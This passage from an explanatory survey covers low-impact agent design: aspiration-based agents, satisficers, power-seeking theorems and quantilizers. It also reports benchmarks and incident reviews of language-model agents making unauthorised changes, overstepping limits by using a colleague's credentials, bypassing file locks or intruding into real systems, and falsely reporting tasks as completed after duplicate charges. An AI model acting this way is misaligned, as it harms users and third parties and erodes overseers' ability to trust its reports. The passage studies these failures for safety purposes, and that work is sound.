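Their paper extends the method to several quantities at once, in finite environments where no state recurs. A designer could require at least a 0.95 probability that the parcel arrives and at most a 0.05 probability that the vase breaks. With $d$ quantities, the agent uses $d+1$ reference policies to track what it can still achieve. It can choose one candidate action by any safety criterion, and it mixes in others as needed to keep the averages on target.

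#### Fourteen apples

The second step leaves the agent free to choose, but it is hard to find a criterion that uses this freedom well. In the designers' example, an agent has seven days to get home with fourteen apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. Two apples a day would be enough. The designers want to avoid extreme actions and try three criteria that look only one step ahead:

| What the agent minimises each day | What it does |
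|---|---|
| How close its remaining target is to the limits of what it can achieve | picks 6, 6 and 2 apples, then rests |
| The size of today's harvest | picks none for four days, then 2, 6 and 6 |
| The sum of both, each suitably scaled | picks 6, 4, 2 and 1, then picks the last apple at some point in the remaining days |

All three reach fourteen and include a day of picking as fast as possible. The first criterion makes the agent hurry so that its remaining target becomes easy. The second makes it put off the work until the deadline forces it to pick at full speed. Adding the two criteria together doesn't help enough, because neither accounts for what the agent will have to do later. Minimising the sum of the squares of all seven harvests would make the agent pick two apples a day.

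Dima and colleagues propose criteria that do look ahead. One is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. It is zero at the end of the task, and the agent computes it backwards:

$$H(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[-\log p(s' \mid s,a) + H(s')\right], \qquad H(s) = \log \sum_a e^{H(s,a)}$$

If every action has a deterministic outcome, $H(s)$ is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open to the agent. The criterion favours states in which the agent could do less, which makes sense as a way to limit its power but can favour breaking the vase. Suppose that for the next nine steps the robot can only wait or, while the vase stands, break it. The robot has ten possible sequences if the vase is intact but only one if it is already broken, so it lowers its disordering potential by breaking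 the vase at once. Relative reachability favours the intact vase because it penalises lost options.

### The harmful plans that remain

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that is good enough. An agent with slack is a satisficer whose standard is $V^* - \delta$, and an aspiration-based agent starts as one if its interval reaches the maximum. Lowering the standard doesn't remove any plan from the acceptable set. When the robot had eleven parcels and enough charge for ten, every optimal policy took the battery from the smoke alarm. A slack of 1 lets the robot leave the alarm alone, but dismantling it remains just as acceptable.

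Slack can even allow new harms. In the 2020 sushi test, reaching the customer's dish takes a detour. An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline would make the detour and take the dish if it had enough slack.

Turner, who had studied which actions tend to be optimal, later extended the argument to satisficers that choose at random among all acceptable outcomes. Suppose a robot can either take a cherry or go on to choose between an apple and a banana. Three different values can be assigned to the fruits in six ways. If only the most valuable fruit is good enough, the robot ends up with the cherry in two of these cases and with the apple or banana in the other four. Turner proved that the same tendency holds for any rule that depends only on expected utility, including rules that aim for a particular value. If gaining power opens up many more outcomes than declining it, most ways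 of shuffling the values among outcomes favour gaining power.

One of the aspiration designers replied that this counting argument seems to assume a uniformly random choice among the acceptable plans, which their agents don't make. The agents are meant to use their freedom to choose plans by safety criteria, including some that measure power-seeking. This answers the theorem as Turner stated it, because an agent that also considers impact or power doesn't decide by expected utility alone. Its safety then depends on how good those criteria are and how firmly it applies them.

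The designers deliberately don't make the agent always choose the action that scores best on the safety criteria. Any list of criteria will probably omit something, and an agent that strictly minimises an incomplete measure may repeat the mistake of maximising an incomplete reward. The designers also expect a randomly chosen action to be less likely to be "special in a harmful way", as Dima and colleagues put it. They take this idea from *quantilizers*, agents that pick at random from the best few per cent of some ordinary range of actions. An aspiration-based agent would choose action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L(a)}$, where $L(a)$ is a combined safety score that is lower for safer actions. A larger $\beta$ brings the choice closer to strict minimisation.

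One way to set $\beta$ is to fix the odds of choosing the safest action over the least safe one. At odds of 9 to 1, a parcel robot choosing between routes A and B would break the vase in one run out of ten, whereas a robot that strictly minimised impact would never break it. Randomness makes the robot less safe whenever the impact measure is right, but gives some protection when it is wrong.

It also makes the number of harmful actions matter again. If one safe action competes with a hundred harmful ones, at the same nine-to-one odds against each, the agent chooses the safe one with probability $9/109$, or about 8 per cent. Turner made a related point about quantilizers. People will probably rerun an agent that picks a useless plan, so most of the plans that accomplish something must be safe, not just most plans overall.

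## Needless and irreversible tool calls by language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a request by calling tools that, for example, search a mailbox, edit a file or cancel an order. Nobody writes out an MDP for such an agent, but people usually score it much as they score the parcel robot. A benchmark checks whether the requested result is there at the end, so a run that also deleted a file or emailed a stranger can score the same as a run that did neither.

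*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make unpermitted changes in 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted changes, and any other change counts as "collateral damage", whether or not it hurts anyone. Eleven models each tried every task once, and all of them now have more capable successors.

The models reached the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs, and 12.8 per cent of those successful runs included an unauthorised change. The second figure overstates the problem for completed work because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask before acting. These tasks have no goal to reach, so every run counts as a success. Without them, the share falls to 4.1 per cent.

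| Request | Unauthorised change | Runs with unauthorised changes in tasks of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Alice's email, when two emails fit | forwards one without asking | 38.8% |
| Reply to a customer about an outage | also comments on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Reply to the latest request | replies to an older or similar one | 7.8% |
| Move a meeting | also sends invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

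The second and fourth rows are closest to redundant actions, because the agent would still fulfil the request without the extra comment or invitations. Replying to the wrong person is an ordinary mistake, which a tie-break would not correct.

Two models with nearly the same success rate can differ greatly in how often they make unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6 per cent of runs and made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent, while GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 88.1 per cent and made such changes in 7.5 per cent.

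Other benchmarks report higher rates because their designers set out to provoke such behaviour. In *SNARE* (2026), about one in five harmless coding requests led to unauthorised extra actions. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) found unsafe actions in 7 to 33 per cent of runs on 24 safety tasks when agents had full instructions for their tools. One agent, asked to clean up a mailbox once, created more than 23 permanent filters. Without the instructions, agents on one framework acted unsafely in at most 4 per cent of runs. They also completed at most 8 per cent of ordinary tasks, so a low rate of unsafe actions may only mean that an agent does very little.

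Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model take over as the user, steering towards a situation that might lead the agent to overstep. They scored three agents from 1 to 10 on how far each exceeded the request. About seven in ten continuations scored 1, and the agents' average scores were between 1.38 and 1.53.

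### Declaring what each tool does

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces a simulated office called EffectWorld. Each tool has one of four declared effects, and each effect implies a rule, so a program can detect unsafe and needless calls without a list of permitted changes for each task.

| Effect | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure: calculates from its inputs | turn "next Friday" into a date | don't call it if the answer is already known |
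| Read: looks at data | find a meeting | don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write: makes a correctable change | move a meeting | read the current data first |
| Destructive: makes a change that can't be taken back | send an email | propose it and wait for confirmation |

The declaration also records which data a tool reads and changes, and whether the tool is *idempotent*, meaning that a second identical call changes nothing further. Moving a meeting to 3 p.m. is idempotent, but sending an email is not.

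A run is "effect-safe" if the user confirmed every destructive call, the agent never repeated a non-idempotent write, and it read the relevant data before changing it. A program checks this by replaying the recorded calls. To succeed at a task, the agent must also reach the goal without changing anything outside it.

Kovalenko and Redchych find needless calls with an optimiser modelled on compilers, which remove steps that have no effect when they translate code. The optimiser tries removing, merging or reordering calls and keeps a change only if the replayed run reaches the same final state with no new errors. This resembles the test for a redundant action, but it compares final states instead of reward. In the test tasks, deliberately wasteful plans averaged 4.52 calls, compared with 2.11 for the best plans.

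The optimiser removes only pure and read calls. It can merge several writes into one, but it never drops a write or a destructive call. Suppose an agent moves a meeting and then moves it back. The final state would be the same without either call, but the optimiser leaves both in place. The run can still count as successful and effect-safe, although colleagues may have seen the meeting move. Its only recorded fault is that it makes more calls than the best plan needs.

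### What training changed

Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 21,000 examples of good tool use from EffectWorld and public collections. They tested it on familiar kinds of office tasks, on a harder set with new kinds of tasks and irrelevant tools, and in an online shop whose tools it had never seen.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar tasks | 52.6% | 99.2% |
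| Success on the harder set | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| Success in the shop | 74.4% | 82.6% |
| Unconfirmed irreversible calls in 547 shop tasks | 7 | 24 |

On 498 familiar tasks, the untrained model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation, while the first trained version made none. In the shop, however, training made the model less careful, though it completed more tasks. When a customer wanted to buy something, the trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks, and they paid again if the customer then objected to the wording of the answer.

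The model had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before doing anything irreversible. It had never seen the tools' declared effects, which only the checking program used. When the researchers added these effects to the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names, unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which was not a statistically significant change. Another version, which learned to decline when none of its tools suited the request, made 64 unconfirmed calls.

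The researchers also tried training on bad examples, such as cancelling a meeting without asking, each paired with a better action at the same point. They compared three versions of this training against a control given the same amount of further training on good examples alone. With the full set of bad examples, all three succeeded less often than the control on the harder set and in the shop.

The problem was partly that the model generalised too broadly from bad examples, some of which showed it handling items one at a time when a single call could handle them all. After one form of training on such examples, its success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96 to 30 per cent.

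One of the three methods, direct preference optimisation, did reduce unconfirmed irreversible calls. The model trained with it made 5 in the shop, compared with the control's 24, but its success rate there was 16.6 percentage points lower.

### When a repeated write looks necessary

Kovalenko and Redchych support their rule against repeated writes by citing a finding that leading agents repeat writes in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes under specific faults. The finding comes from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026). Li tested agents on tasks such as charging customers and publishing announcements, and deliberately disrupted the network.

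| What happens to the agent's request | Episodes with a duplicate, six leading models |
|---|---|
| It takes effect, but the reply is lost | 0.5% |
| It times out and takes effect later | 56% |
| The network delivers it twice | 74% |

No duplicates occurred without faults. In the last row, the agent sees an ordinary success message and may have sent the request only once, so saying that agents "repeat" these writes is misleading.

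The problem in the second row is harder to fix than it looks. Suppose an agent tries to charge a customer and the request times out. The request may have been lost, or it may take effect in ten minutes. If the agent checks now, it sees no charge in either case. An agent guaranteed to complete a lost charge within five minutes must therefore resend the request, so it will charge the customer twice if the first request was only late. Li proves that no strategy based on checking can avoid this unless there is a known limit on the delay.

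The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request per key, so resending a request with the same key is harmless. When Li made keys available for every write that needed one, the overall duplicate rate in the test fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when they retried.

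When an agent sends a second charge, it can't yet tell whether that charge is redundant or the only one that will ever go through, so a preference for fewer actions can't rule it out. Users can't rely on the agent's report either, because agents described the task as completed in 90 per cent of the episodes with a duplicate charge.

### Learning whether to act, ask or step back

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a separate controller to choose whether an agent should next ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one.

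Records of past runs show only what followed from the choice the agent made. To learn about the alternatives, the researchers saved a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried each available kind of step from the same state, and let the agent finish the task. They scored each choice $a$ as

$$Q(a) = p_{\text{success}} - \lambda c - \eta\, p_{\text{critical}}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the interaction and $p_{\text{critical}}$ is the probability of an irreversible action without the required authorisation. The weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ make this a penalty, not a tie-break. In one set of experiments both were 1. An unauthorised irreversible action that completes the task then scores the same as failing harmlessly at the same interaction cost. A rule that put success first would choose the unauthorised action.

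On unfamiliar tasks, the controller raised the average benchmark score of three agents by 0.02 to 0.06. These gains depended on a rule that returned control to the agent after the controller proposed the same kind of step three times in a row. In a separate comparison on familiar groups of tasks, the score rose by 0.034 with this rule but fell by 0.071 when the controller kept control throughout.

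The agents did not become safer, as unauthorised irreversible actions became more frequent in every evaluation for which Liu and colleagues give figures. The researchers describe the result as being about competence. The training data was also noisy because they tried each step only once. When they repeated the procedure three times, the best choice changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

### Telling the agent what it may do

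A simpler approach is to state the limits in the request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely do this, so an agent usually has to infer what it may touch. A benchmark that states the limits may test only whether the agent can follow that instruction. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing such an instruction from one benchmark raised the rate of unrequested actions by the coding agent Claude Code from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent.

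Tool providers can supply some of the missing information. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent. As Kovalenko and Redchych note, these marks are advisory, and agents may never have learned to act on them.

An agent can also misapply a rule. In one office test by Li and colleagues, a legal document said not to change certain contracts before the client had been notified. The agent had separate instructions to ignore commands hidden in documents. It noticed the restriction, classified it as a hidden command and changed all five contracts.

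### Needless actions and harmful means

An unrequested comment on a ticket is redundant. Other harmful actions are how an agent completes its task, so it may be unable to finish without them.

The audits by Lim and Neo include both kinds. In one situation the user only asks questions, so any change to the code is needless. In another, the user asks the agent to submit some code, but the system rejects the agent's credentials and a colleague's are within reach. In a third, the agent must edit a file that turns out to be locked. Using the colleague's credentials or getting round the lock may be the only way to finish the task, so there may be no harmless plan that ties with these.

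The agents overstepped in between 1 and 94 per cent of sessions, depending on the model and the situation. A written prohibition stopped two of the three models from getting round the lock, but the third, Kimi K3, sometimes still did. *ClashBench* (2026) tests for another harmful method, in which an agent succeeds by interfering with other useful work on the same computer. Such interference is a practical version of taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about.

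In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

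The agents caused most of the harm as a means of completing the task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, and describes part of the problem as a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". For example, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package because it expected the practice target to install it, but fifteen outside systems installed it instead.

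The case of Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to classify. It had to find the name of a user at a fictional company, and it searched the records of a real company with almost the same name. Given all the facts, the whole search was needless because the answer couldn't be there, but on the model's assumptions it might have succeeded. The model also deleted a user account, which seems needless even on those assumptions, since it only had to find a name.

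A tie-break might therefore have prevented the deletion, but not the intrusions, which seemed to offer some chance of success.

Agents could not always give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but that command and seven later attempts to quit all failed. In another incident, an internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down. When Anthropic replayed that run with an added option to end the task without a penalty, the model always took it within four turns of discovering the loss. An agent that strictly maximised its chance of success would have carried on, so a working null action can help these models in cases where a tie-break would not.

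Reminding the model of its limits also helped, but the effect faded quickly. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run and inserted a message restricting the model to the systems named in the task, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. When the message came three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40 per cent. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

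Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. An impact measure that relied on the model's own account of what was real would have penalised it for almost no damage.
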